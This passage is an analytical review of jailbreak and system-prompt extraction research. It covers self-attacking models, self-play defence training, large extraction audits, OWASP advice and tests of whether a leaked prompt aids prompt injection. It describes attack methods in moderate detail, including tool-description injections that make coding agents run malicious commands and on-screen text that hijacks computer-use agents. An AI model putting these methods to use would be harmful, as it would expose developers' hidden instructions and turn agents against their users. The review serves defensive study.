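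| Celebrities | Any real name (ASR) | Correct name | ASR with standard techniques only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American | 76% | 75% | 4% |
| Chinese | 32% | 22% | 2% |
| Thai | 21% | 9% | 0% |

The last column shows the baseline, which uses three techniques from earlier jailbreak research and no model-written text. AutoJailbreak adds the same three techniques to its own prompts.

GPT-4 judged the ASR, counting a reply as a success if it contained a real person's name, even if it was the wrong person's. This made little difference for the American celebrities, but more than half of the names GPT-4V gave for the Thai celebrities were wrong. For one of them, it gave a name in 44% of tests and never the right one. The count of correct names may be slightly too low, since it relied on matching text and some names have several spellings. Among Chinese celebrities, the ASR ranged from 0% for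 one actor to 90% for another, so success often depended on whether GPT-4V knew the face.

These results weaken the case that SASP needed the leak. The SASP paper didn't test the added techniques without the leaked prompt, but AutoJailbreak comes close to doing so. It reached 76% on average and 95% at best, against 99% for SASP with manual changes. Wu, Huang and colleagues also found that the attacker model sometimes mistakenly wrote text that wasn't a jailbreak, yet this text could still achieve a high ASR once they attached the standard techniques. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a jailbreak has to resemble the system prompt.

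The two experiments differ in several ways, though. AutoJailbreak attacked GPT-4V through OpenAI's API and SASP probably attacked it through ChatGPT, so the system prompts in place probably differed. Wu, Huang and colleagues also used the 2023 work to draw up their list of celebrities GPT-4V could recognise, so the leak had some influence on the choice of test, but not on the prompts. And AutoJailbreak searched well over a thousand candidates, whereas each SASP run stopped after two.

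So the leak may still have saved effort. In SASP, 12% of runs found a jailbreak with their first candidate. In AutoJailbreak's first stage, 4.5% of candidates worked once and 0.25% worked reliably. Assuming the two targets were equally hard to break, the leak made a first candidate roughly 3 times as likely to work if SASP counted single successes, or almost 50 times as likely if it required reliable ones. The 4.5% rate could also explain why SASP's loop found nothing without the leak, since at that rate ten runs of two steps each would all fail about 40% of the time.

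### Whether a model is its own best attacker

SASP's designers expected a model to attack itself well because it understands its own safety training. A fair test would compare attacks on the same target by a copy of that target and by a different, equally capable model, with the same number of tries and the same judge. Several studies have run similar tests, but none of them meets all these conditions.

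IRIS is a jailbreaking method that uses one model as both attacker and target. In *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation*, Ramesh, Dou and Xu (2024) report that it succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-4 Turbo. They used a human judge because earlier work had found that GPT-4 counted harmless replies as jailbreaks. An older method, PAIR, used a much weaker model, Vicuna-13B, as its attacker and succeeded on 60% for GPT-4 and 44% for GPT-4 Turbo. But Ramesh and colleagues took the PAIR figures from an earlier paper, and the two methods differ in more than the attacker model.

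Ramesh and colleagues also tested each model's finished prompts on the other model. Against GPT-4, 98% of its own prompts succeeded, compared with 76% of GPT-4 Turbo's. Against GPT-4 Turbo, 92% of its own succeeded, compared with 78% of GPT-4's. The researchers call this a self-jailbreak effect. It could equally be an effect of tuning, since the loop had revised each prompt in response to its target's refusals and did not revise it again for the other model. Another attacker with access to the same refusals might have written equally good prompts.

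Much of IRIS's success doesn't depend on the self-written prompts. IRIS also has a second step, which works on the target's reply instead. When Ramesh and colleagues started this step from irrelevant text, it still succeeded on 44% of requests for GPT-4 and 74% for GPT-4 Turbo.

Other transfer results are evidence against a self-attack advantage. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak robustness with its own experiments, found that several attacks, including PAIR, succeeded more often on average against a new target than against the model they were developed on. An attack can therefore work very well on a model that had no part in making it. Attacks aren't necessarily less effective against related models, though, because the new targets may have been easier to break (one was the small LLaMA-3.2-3B).

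The results of Panfilov and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that an attacker's success depends on how capable it is relative to its target. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Against any one target, success fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. On this account, a more capable model should be a better attacker than a copy of the target. Scores in social sciences such as psychology best predicted success, which suggests that the useful skill is persuasion. However, Panfilov and colleagues had removed the attackers' safety training, which may also have removed the self-knowledge that SASP was supposed to exploit.

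Capability would also explain a result in AutoJailbreak, where GPT-4's attacks on GPT-4V had an average success rate of 20%, compared with 10% for GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 is more closely related to GPT-4V than GPT-3.5 is, but it is also more capable.

The reasoning models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested in 2025 needed no special knowledge of their targets. Each attacker received general instructions and had ten turns of conversation. The paper's headline attack success rate (ASR) of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got a maximum-harm reply from at least one target under at least one attacker, so it is a poor guide to how any one attacker did against any one target. DeepSeek-R1 got such a reply from at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Claude 4 Sonnet was the most resistant target, giving such a reply to at least one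 attacker on 2.9% of requests. GPT-4o did so on 61% and DeepSeek-V3, the least resistant, on 90%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was both an attacker and a target in this experiment, but rates pooled over many opponents can't show whether it did unusually well against itself. Qwen3 235B's poor result shows that an attacker can fail for reasons unrelated to what it knows about the target. *IDEATOR* (2024), for example, extends self-attack to vision-language models. A high success rate there would need the same control before it could be attributed to self-knowledge.

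On balance, the attacker's general ability and the chance to learn from the target's replies seem to matter more than whether attacker and target are the same model. An experiment by Wallace and colleagues, who trained a single attacker against nine models and tried the attacks developed for each one on the other eight, fits this view. The attacks often failed on the other models because the attacker had learned to probe each opponent for its particular weaknesses.

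### Self-play as a defence

Developers can use the same procedure to make a model safer by training the target on the attacks that succeed. A fixed set of attacks is of limited use, since a model can learn to resist those attacks and stay vulnerable to new ones. In self-play, the attacker and the defender train at the same time, so that the attacks become harder to resist as the defender improves.

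GPT-Red is the largest published example. In each round, the training software picks a task, a defender and a place where an attacker could plausibly insert text, such as one search result. The attacker tests versions of its text on the defender and submits one, and the defender then does the task with that text in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works. The defender must both resist the attack and complete the task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model.

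The cleanest evidence that self-play helps comes from a smaller controlled experiment. Wallace and colleagues trained copies of a small GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its attacks on the defender, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The third produced the most robust defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. Self-play improved safety by 17% more than training the defender alone against a static attacker, and the model also scored higher on a general test of helpfulness. Improvements against PAIR, an attack that revises its prompts in response to the target, ranged from 39% to 51% across three models.

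OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. The gains were large:

- On one class of attack that imitates a trusted role, which Ye and colleagues discovered independently, the share that the model resisted rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.
- GPT-5.6 resisted every attack that human red-teamers had written for a 2025 competition, after a person corrected one grading error.
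- When GPT-Red wrote fresh attacks for the same competition scenarios, its ASR against GPT-5.6 was below 4%.

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many other ways, so the first result can't be credited entirely to GPT-Red. The human attacks were fixed texts from the previous year, which nobody had adapted to GPT-5.6. The third test is more demanding because GPT-Red could try its attacks on the model before submitting them. But GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red had been trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do considerably better.

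Wallace and colleagues ran harder tests as well, on types of task and strong attacks that they had kept out of GPT-5.6's training. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best case, which means that in the worst case nearly half may still have worked. (The tests left out the other safeguards that surround OpenAI's products, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.)

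All of these gains concern prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and images, the categories that an attack like SASP falls into. GPT-Red can produce attack images, such as a realistic receipt with a malicious address on it, but robustness to text attacks doesn't necessarily carry over to images. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, tested equivalent text and visual attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5. The text attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time and the visual attacks 40.9%.

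## Extracting system prompts from commercial models in 2026

The 2023 attack on GPT-4V began by extracting a system prompt, which no outsider could check because only OpenAI had the real one. Two groups tried extraction on a much larger scale in 2026. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) claims success on all 41 commercial models tested. In the Nevan audit, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues put a secret code in the system prompts of 363 models and got it back from 296. Nevan is much better evidence that models leak, despite its lower success rate, because the 100% in *Just Ask* mostly measures whether a model describes itself consistently. Both groups attacked with text alone, so their results cover neither image input nor agents that operate a computer through its screen.

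### How JustAsk searches

Zheng and colleagues' attack, JustAsk, uses a coding agent, which is a language model that can run programs and plan over many steps. The agent could send text to a target model and read the replies, but it knew nothing about the target's prompt or defences. It had 20 attempts per model and chose from 28 strategies the researchers wrote by hand, 14 for a single message and 14 for a longer conversation.

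Choosing a strategy is like playing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The agent picks the strategy s with the highest value of

r̄ₛ + c √( ln N / nₛ )

Here nₛ is the number of attempts with that strategy, r̄ₛ is the share of them that have worked so far, N is the number of attempts with all strategies, and c is √2. The first term favours strategies that have worked, and the second favours strategies the agent has rarely tried. After ten attempts, a strategy that worked twice in five tries has a value of about 1.36. One that failed on its only try has a value of 2.15, so the agent tries it again.

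This kind of learning can't have mattered much in the main test. Twenty attempts aren't enough to try all 28 strategies once, and about 85% of the models counted as successes on the first attempt. A separate test on Claude Sonnet 4, with a system prompt the researchers knew, also suggests that extraction takes little skill. An agent that made a plain request, using none of the strategies, got text with a similarity of 0.80 to the true prompt. JustAsk got 0.76 with three attempts and 0.89 with ten.

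The researchers report that 33 of the 41 models revealed their system prompts after a single request, and the other 8 only after a longer conversation. They describe those 8 as mainly GPT models, but their full results include only one OpenAI model among them.

### What counted as success

For nearly all of the 41 models, Zheng and colleagues had no true prompt to compare with. They measured instead whether a model's answers agreed with each other:

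1. The agent uses the same strategy twice and compares the two answers.
2. It uses a different strategy and compares that answer with the earlier ones.
3. The average of the two results is the consistency score. A score of at least 0.7 counts as a successful extraction.

To compare two answers A and B, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

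sim(A, B) = (e_A · e_B) / (|e_A| |e_B|)

Training gives a model stable things to say about itself, so it can make up similar instructions each time, even though the method assumes that made-up instructions should differ. In the researchers' worked example, two answers have a similarity of 0.891. Both describe an AI assistant from "Company Y" that tries to be helpful, safe and honest and refuses harmful requests. Almost any chatbot could give either answer without a system prompt.

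The 100% figure also depends on the threshold. All 41 models pass at 0.7, where the lowest score was 0.715, but only 37 pass at 0.75, 30 at 0.80 and 19 at 0.85. Zheng and colleagues say they chose 0.7 by looking at the scores of successful and failed attempts. It would have been better to run the attack on models with an empty system prompt and compare the scores. They report no such control, though it would have been easy to run on the 23 models with published weights, which anyone with enough hardware can run without a prompt.

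Their records also cast doubt on the consistency scores, which measure agreement between answers obtained with the same strategy or with different ones. Either score requires at least two answers, but the log for MiniMax M2.1 shows a single attempt and a remark that no more validation was necessary. The results still give that model both scores. According to a note on the full results, the researchers recorded agreement within a strategy for only 2 models and agreement between strategies for 32, yet the table contains both figures for all 41. Some of these discrepancies may be errors in the write-up, but a reader can't tell which scores were measured.

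### What the models disclosed

Zheng and colleagues graded the extracted texts. Their percentages correspond to one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, that revealed its prompt word for word (2%), 12 that gave a detailed account with specific rules (29%), and 28 that gave their basic identity and some generic guidelines (68%). From each of those 28, an attacker learned roughly the model's name and that it is meant to be helpful, honest and harmless.

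Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and five of those named OpenAI at least once. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to training data that contained other models' output, which is probably right. But that explanation undermines their claim to have extracted a prompt from these models, since a company is unlikely to write a system prompt that credits a competitor. Six of the eleven did not name the right developer under any strategy. Another model, StepFun's Step3, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on how the agent asked. Its consistency score was 0.770, so it counted as a success.

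Some of the 41 models may also have had no system prompt to extract. Zheng and colleagues reached them through OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one API. Customers usually write the system prompt themselves when they use a model this way, and a customer who writes none may be talking to a model that has none. The researchers don't establish that the models had hidden prompts, though some probably did. Perplexity's search assistant described rules about sources that look like product instructions, and Grok's answer contained markup that a model would be unlikely to invent. An open-weight model with no product built around it was more likely describing its own training.

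The researchers found that 96% of the extracted texts mention avoiding harm, 91% helpfulness and 89% truthfulness, and they take this as evidence that developers have converged on the same principles. That may be true, but these figures could come from how models describe themselves rather than from any system prompt.

### Checks against known prompts

Zheng and colleagues could compare the extracted text with the real prompt in a few cases. The table lists the four cases where they identify the source of the real prompt.

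| System | Source of the true prompt | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code (a helper agent within Anthropic's coding tool) | Decompiled software package | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI's own publication | 0.89 |
| Gemini CLI (Google's command-line coding tool) | Open source code | 0.872 |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI's command-line coding tool) | Open source code | 0.671 |

These results are evidence of extraction. The text extracted from Claude Code included the same restrictions on changing files as the decompiled version. The text extracted from Grok included the correct tags and details of xAI's products, which a generic self-description would not. The models might instead have learned parts of the developers' text in training, since it was already public in some form, but that seems a less likely explanation for such close matches.

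But three of the four are coding tools that the researchers tested separately. Only Grok is among the 41 models, so the main result has only one direct check against a true prompt, on the one model that quoted its prompt word for word. That check provides little evidence about the 28 models that gave generic answers.

A high similarity score also doesn't mean the extraction is complete. The embedding measures overall meaning, so a good summary can score well while omitting the one exception an attacker would want.

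Zheng and colleagues offer two more arguments that their scores are valid. One is that the extracted texts have the structure expected from research on the instruction hierarchy, with 91% containing an explicit order of priorities. But a model inventing a plausible prompt would probably produce the same structure. The 91% figure is also hard to reconcile with the full results, which mark a priority order in only 12 of the 41 models.

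The other argument is that consistency and similarity to a known prompt had a correlation of 0.94 over long conversations. This is useful evidence where a prompt exists, although both measures could rise together simply because the model keeps saying more. It doesn't show what happens where there is no prompt. A high consistency score can also accompany a mediocre extraction. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.874 for consistency in the main test, but when the researchers gave it a known prompt in a later experiment, the extracted text scored only 0.600 for similarity to that prompt. The two tests used different prompts, so this comparison is rough.

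### A planted secret in 363 models

Nevan avoids most of these problems because Zoppi Serpa and colleagues wrote the system prompt themselves. Every model received the same prompt, which contained the code and an instruction never to reveal it. Only an exact match counted as a leak.

Each of the code's 16 positions can hold any of 62 letters and digits, so there are 62¹⁶ possible codes, or about 5 × 10²⁸. A model can't produce the right one by chance, but it can easily produce an instruction to be helpful and honest without having been given one. The researchers also know that each model had a prompt to leak, because they sent it. They used OpenRouter too, but here the intermediary doesn't affect how to interpret a success.

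The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a human researcher steered it for part of the campaign. Software between the agent and the targets blanked out the code in every reply. The agent learned whether it had succeeded but never saw the code, so it couldn't give the code to another model to repeat back.

Of the 363 models, 296 (82%) revealed the code and 50 did not. The researchers discarded the other 17, which had become unavailable, didn't return text or required an age check. Among the remaining 346, the rate was 86%.

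Requiring an exact match makes the count conservative, since a model that revealed half the code, or an encoded version of it, counts as a failure for the attacker. However, the attacker had no fixed number of tries and needed only one success, so an attacker with a single try against a random model should expect a success rate below 82%.

The researchers also stopped testing each model once it had leaked its system prompt. The techniques they had prepared extracted prompts from 234 models, techniques from the literature worked on two more, and the agent, working on its own, extracted prompts from another 59 in about five and a half hours. Human steering then added only one in roughly 2,700 conversations, so the remaining models resisted many attempts. Because each technique was tried only on models that had resisted the earlier ones, the numbers don't show which technique works best.

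The models that did not reveal the code are mostly recent ones from large developers. About half of the 50 are OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-5.6 family. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 also resisted, while Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5 leaked. Newer models were not always more resistant, since GPT-5 resisted but the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 leaked. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues warn that failing to extract a code doesn't prove that a model is secure, because a technique they didn't try may work.

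JustAsk succeeded on every model it tested, but the newest dates from January 2026, so none of these resistant models were included. Zheng and colleagues conclude that prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology. That is too strong, since 50 models kept a code secret throughout the Nevan campaign, but it may well be true of the older models. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex and o1 were in both studies, and all three revealed Nevan's code. They will therefore disclose text from a system prompt when they have one, although JustAsk doesn't show that they had one in its test.

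### Why a leaked code is not a jailbreak

As Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point out, Nevan doesn't measure jailbreaking. Only the developer's instruction protects a random code, whereas safety training also makes a model refuse harmful requests. The code also has no meaning, which limits how far the result applies to real secrets. A model might guard a string more carefully if the system prompt said it was an API key or part of a patient's record. The researchers didn't test this, or finished products, which may check the output before the user sees it.

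There is some evidence that products leak their system prompts as well. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues, which found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions) were vulnerable to system prompt extraction. They also cite a 2023 attack on 36 commercial applications. Of these, 31 were vulnerable to prompt injection, and the results included stolen prompts.

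### Telling a model not to disclose its prompt

Nevan's system prompt included an instruction to protect the code, but most models revealed the code anyway. The audit didn't test any model without that instruction, so it can't show whether the instruction helped. Zheng and colleagues tested this by giving four models a known system prompt with either no added instruction, a simple one-sentence instruction not to disclose it, or a detailed instruction of about 2,500 characters. The detailed instruction listed the kinds of strategy that JustAsk uses and told the model to refuse if it recognised any of them. The scores measure how similar the extracted text is to the known prompt, so lower is better for the defender.

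| Model | No instruction | Simple instruction | Detailed instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple instruction lowered the average by 6% and the detailed one by 18.4%. Almost two thirds of the simple instruction's effect came from Grok, and Claude's score rose slightly.

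The simple instruction's effect could be due to chance. In another of the researchers' experiments, scores from repeated runs of JustAsk against the same model had a standard deviation of about 0.06. If each score in the table comes from one run with that much variation, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.04. The simple instruction's drop of 0.043 is about one standard error. The detailed instruction's drop of 0.132 is about three, so it is probably real.

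The size of that drop is harder to judge, because nobody measured the baseline score of a model that discloses nothing. Zheng and colleagues built the known prompts partly from what the models had said about themselves in the main test, so a model that ignored its prompt and described its own training would still produce something similar. If such a model scored 0.5, the detailed instruction would have cut the excess over that baseline from 0.219 to 0.087, a reduction of 60%. With a baseline of zero, the reduction is the reported 18.4%. Zheng and colleagues infer that attackers can still extract substantial information because every model stayed above 0.5 even with the detailed instruction, but that inference isn't safe without knowing the baseline.

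Other features of the test make the defence look better than it is. The detailed instruction described the attacker's own techniques, which a developer wouldn't normally know, and JustAsk couldn't invent new strategies in response. The researchers also report no test on harmless requests. A model told to watch for 28 kinds of trick might refuse a user who only wants to know what the assistant can do. The researchers call 18.4% the practical upper limit for this kind of protection on commercial APIs, but testing one instruction on four models can't establish an upper or a lower limit.

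### An assistant that kept its prompt and leaked other data

A system prompt can stay secret while the application around it leaks information. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes such a case from the security company Quarkslab, which a client had asked to attack a customer-support assistant in a pre-production environment, where developers test software before release. More than 200 attempts failed to extract the assistant's system prompt.

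The first 129 attempts tried to make the assistant say something about itself, and all failed. The testers then changed their approach, and their second attempt with the new one extracted some information. They eventually obtained the names of the agents that made up the system, its tool calls, internal procedures for support staff, and the output of its safety classifier, which flags suspicious messages.

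El Yadini says the protection failed because it was only in the system prompt. An instruction there made the model refuse questions about itself, but nothing checked its answers before they reached the user. El Yadini thinks filtering the output is the only lasting fix. This is one case, and the published demonstration runs on a simplified copy that Quarkslab built with GPT-4.1 mini because it didn't know which model the client used. The copy shows how the leak can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

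This assistant's classifier output may be more useful to an attacker than its system prompt, since it shows which messages the system flags as suspicious and lets the attacker adjust the next one. An extraction study that looked only for the system prompt would have recorded the assistant as a complete success for the defender.

### Secrecy as a policy

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It recommends keeping passwords and keys out of the prompt, enforcing permissions in ordinary software, and checking the model's output with an independent system.

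Even if a prompt's exact wording stays secret, an attacker can learn many of its rules by using the application and watching what it refuses. OWASP argues that if disclosing a rule causes damage, the underlying fault is usually that only the model enforced it. In one of OWASP's examples, a bank's chatbot has a prompt that sets a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. An attacker who reads this may try to get the chatbot to approve more, but knowing the limit doesn't help if the bank's payment software enforces it.

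OWASP describes a scenario in which an attacker extracts a system prompt containing prohibitions, then uses prompt injection to bypass them. It gives no evidence that extracting the prompt makes the injection easier.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list in August. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, it renames system prompt leakage "hidden context exposure" and extends it to anything an attacker can read back that users aren't supposed to see. The Quarkslab case fits the new category much better than the old one. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the category eighth of ten, one place lower than in 2025. The security vendor SecureFlag interprets it as advice to design an application as if attackers could discover all of its hidden text. Prompt injection is still first, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest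 LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP similarly advises assuming that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model can do when that happens.

The extraction studies support treating system prompts as public, even though not every prompt leaks. A developer whose prompt hasn't leaked in 200 attempts, or 2,000, still can't know whether an untried technique would work. Models also change, and GPT-5.1 revealed a code that GPT-5 had not. Treating the prompt as public has little downside for a developer unless the prompt itself is valuable, for example because a competitor could copy it.

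### When the prompt is already public

Some companies make their system prompts public. According to Zheng and colleagues, xAI released Grok's on GitHub in 2025. The prompts of Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are in their source code, and others have recovered Claude Code's by decompiling the program. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also mention unofficial GitHub repositories that contain extracted prompts from more than 30 AI products and have over 137,000 stars. Those texts may be out of date or partly invented, since the people who collected them usually had as much trouble verifying them as anyone else.

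If a developer has published the exact prompt in use, extracting it gives an attacker nothing new. Extraction can still show whether the published text is the one in use, but only a word-for-word extraction would reveal a small change. A similarity of 0.89 is compatible with an added or missing sentence.

A leak can also reveal what a developer's published system prompt leaves out, such as tool descriptions, retrieved documents, or the instructions of another company that builds on the model. If a shop builds its assistant on Grok, an attacker can read xAI's rules in the prompt xAI publishes, but not the shop's.

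Zheng and colleagues argue that extraction is reconnaissance for later attacks, but they don't test this by attacking with the prompts they extracted. Published prompts would make it easier to compare attackers who have the real prompt with those who have an invented one or none, because nobody could doubt that the real one was genuine.

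## What an attacker gains from knowing the system prompt

Reports of real attacks suggest that a leaked system prompt can be useful to an attacker. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes a flaw in Windsurf, a coding assistant. Attackers could use information in Windsurf's leaked prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool and steal sensitive configuration files. But the tool was already poorly protected, and an attacker might have found it without the prompt.

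Measuring how much a leaked system prompt helps an attacker requires the same attacker to attack the same target with and without it, using the same number of attempts and the same success criterion. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the last two conditions matter. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two of the eight attacks they tested. Attacks in less widely used languages had an average success rate of 96.0% when the researchers looked for keywords in the replies, but 2.7% when a model graded the replies.

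Most of the later tests also share a weakness with SASP's ablation, because they give the attacker without the leaked prompt no substitute, not even an invented one.

### Adversarial utility

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, present an extraction method called ExtraHerO and measure how much the extracted prompt helps in a later attack. They call this gain adversarial utility:

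adversarial utility = ASR with the extracted prompt − ASR without it

ExtraHerO starts from a template of a typical system prompt, with slots for the role, tools, workflow, output format and constraints. One model compares the target's replies with the template and notes what is missing, and another writes the next query. The search stops when the replies add nothing new.

Li and colleagues tested the extraction method on GPT-4o with 150 system prompts, some synthetic and some from real products, and compared it with five others. The later attack was a prompt injection meant to make GPT-4o print a fixed, harmless sentence. The table also shows how many of the true prompt's structural keywords (such as its role, tool names and rules) each method recovered.

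| Extraction method | Keywords recovered | Injection ASR | Adversarial utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extracted prompt | – | 13.3% | – |
| O2P | 0.3% | 40.7% | 27.3 points |
| PRSA | 4.8% | 52.7% | 39.3 points |
| Naive | 16.5% | 54.0% | 40.7 points |
| RTS | 20.0% | 66.7% | 53.3 points |
| T-GPS | 10.4% | 70.7% | 57.3 points |
| ExtraHerO | 30.9% | 76.7% | 63.3 points |

ExtraHerO improves adversarial utility on chatbots by 63.3 points over having no system prompt. The 6.0% improvement given in the paper's abstract is its lead over the next-best method, T-GPS, not the gain from having the prompt. The rates are consistent with one test for each of the 150 system prompts. If so, ExtraHerO succeeded 115 times and T-GPS 106 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

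The 63.3 points can't all be credited to the leak, however, because Li and colleagues worded the request differently with and without the extracted prompt. GPT-4o had no safety reason to refuse to print a harmless sentence, so the 13.3% may mostly reflect how it reacts to the wording used without the extracted prompt.

The O2P result gives a rough idea of how much the wording contributed. O2P recovered almost none of the keywords, but its text still tripled the success rate. If the new wording achieves about 40.7% with a nearly worthless leak, the contents of a better leak add at most 36 points, which would still be a large effect. Across the six methods, the correlation between keywords recovered and ASR is about 0.8. This also suggests that the contents matter, although six methods are very few and T-GPS beat RTS with half as many keywords.

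Li and colleagues think the injection depends on a prompt's most important constraints and tolerates errors in the rest. Another possibility is that any text on roughly the right subject would work. They had all 150 true prompts, so they could have run the attack with the true prompt or with a different application's prompt, but they report neither test. If a different application's prompt worked as well as the leaked one, the leak would have contributed nothing.

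An instruction not to disclose the system prompt reduced ExtraHerO's keyword recovery from 49.9% to 14.6%, but the injection wasn't repeated with the keywords that still leaked. T-GPS reached an attack success rate of 70.7% with only 10.4% of the keywords, so a developer shouldn't assume that a partial leak is harmless.

All of this concerns prompt injection. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) warns that success at injection, jailbreaking or extraction doesn't establish success at the other two. As with the code in the Nevan audit, the attacker had only the developer's instructions to overcome. The 76.7% therefore shows that GPT-4o would often abandon its assigned task, but is little evidence of whether the model would give dangerous advice.

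### Agents that read a screen

Li and colleagues ran a second test on six agents that operate phones, web browsers and desktop computers. The attacker controlled a web page and tried to make the agent abandon the user's task by placing visible text on the page, which the agent read from the screen.

Here a separate model read the extracted prompt and picked out the action that would end the task, and the attack then named that action. Without the prompt, the attack could only describe the aim. The rest of the wording stayed the same, so this comparison is cleaner than the one on the chatbot.

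The abstract's figure of 30.5% for agents again compares ExtraHerO with other extraction methods. Li and colleagues chart the success rates for individual agents but don't state the average gain over having no prompt. The 30.5% may be closer to that gain than the 6.0% was on the chatbot, because the other methods recovered no keywords in 24 of 30 tests on the agents. The prompt didn't help equally on every agent, and the researchers report a drop in performance on the web agent Browser Use. They then used its leaked tool list to send the agent to a different page.

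An attacker might not need to extract the system prompt to learn an action's name. Browser Use is on GitHub, for example, and an attacker could also guess likely names. Li and colleagues didn't test guesses.

### Two tests that changed less

Two earlier studies, both from 2025, come closer to changing only the attacker's knowledge. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on simulated versions of five coding agents, all running on Claude 4 Sonnet. The attacker could add a tool to the agent and hide an instruction in the tool's description. An attack succeeded if the agent ran a malicious command regardless of what the user had asked. A model wrote the descriptions and revised them for up to 20 rounds, producing two new versions per round.

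Xie and colleagues ran this search without the agent's internal prompt (its system prompt and tool definitions), with a related, publicly available version, and with the exact prompt. They tested each setup on 100 combinations of a command and a user's request.

| Agent | No prompt | Related public version | Exact prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% |
| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% |
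| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% |

The average gain of 50 points is the best evidence that knowing a prompt helps an attacker, at least against this kind of agent. The gain ranged from 10 points on Cline to 87 on Cursor. The related version of the prompt worked as well on average as the exact one, so keeping the current wording secret gives a developer little protection if an older version is public.

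In Xie and colleagues' study, the attacker learned from the real system prompt how the agent calls its tools and when it asks the user for permission. The attacker also imitated the style of the agent's existing tool descriptions. Xie and colleagues didn't test an invented prompt, which could supply a plausible style but not the correct names. Comparing the two would show whether the style or the names mattered.

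Knowing the prompt was also not enough by itself. In another test, attacks developed on Claude 4 Sonnet with more training examples succeeded 87% of the time. When the researchers tried them on the same five simulated agents running on GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average success rate fell to 26%, and on Copilot it fell from 85% to almost zero. The agents' prompts had not changed, so most of the attack's success depended on tuning it to a particular model.

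Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, studied attacks on customer-service agents by an attacker who knows the company policy in their system prompt. An attack succeeded if the agent did something the policy forbade, such as cancelling a ticket that wasn't eligible. The attacking system, CRAFT, has one module that reads the policy and others that plan the conversation.

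With GPT-4o as both attacker and target, CRAFT succeeded in 70.0% of conversations about airline bookings, and in 55.0% without the module that reads the policy. A simulated customer with neither a plan nor the policy succeeded in 42.5%, so planning and knowledge of the policy seem to have contributed about equally.

The 15-point gain from the policy is less certain than it looks, because there were only 20 tasks, with four conversations each. If a task counts as broken when any of its four conversations succeeded, CRAFT broke 17 tasks with the policy module and 15 without it. An attacker willing to try each task four times would therefore have broken two more of the 20 tasks by reading the policy.

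The value of knowing a rule probably depends on the kind of rule. Airline policies have exceptions, and an attacker who has read them knows which circumstances to claim. Nakash and colleagues also tested shop assistants with a simpler rule, which was to verify the customer's identity before any sensitive action. The full CRAFT attack succeeded against them only 2.5% of the time, with GPT-4o again attacking itself. This fits the idea that a leaked prompt helps by revealing exceptions, although the researchers didn't repeat the shop test without the policy module.

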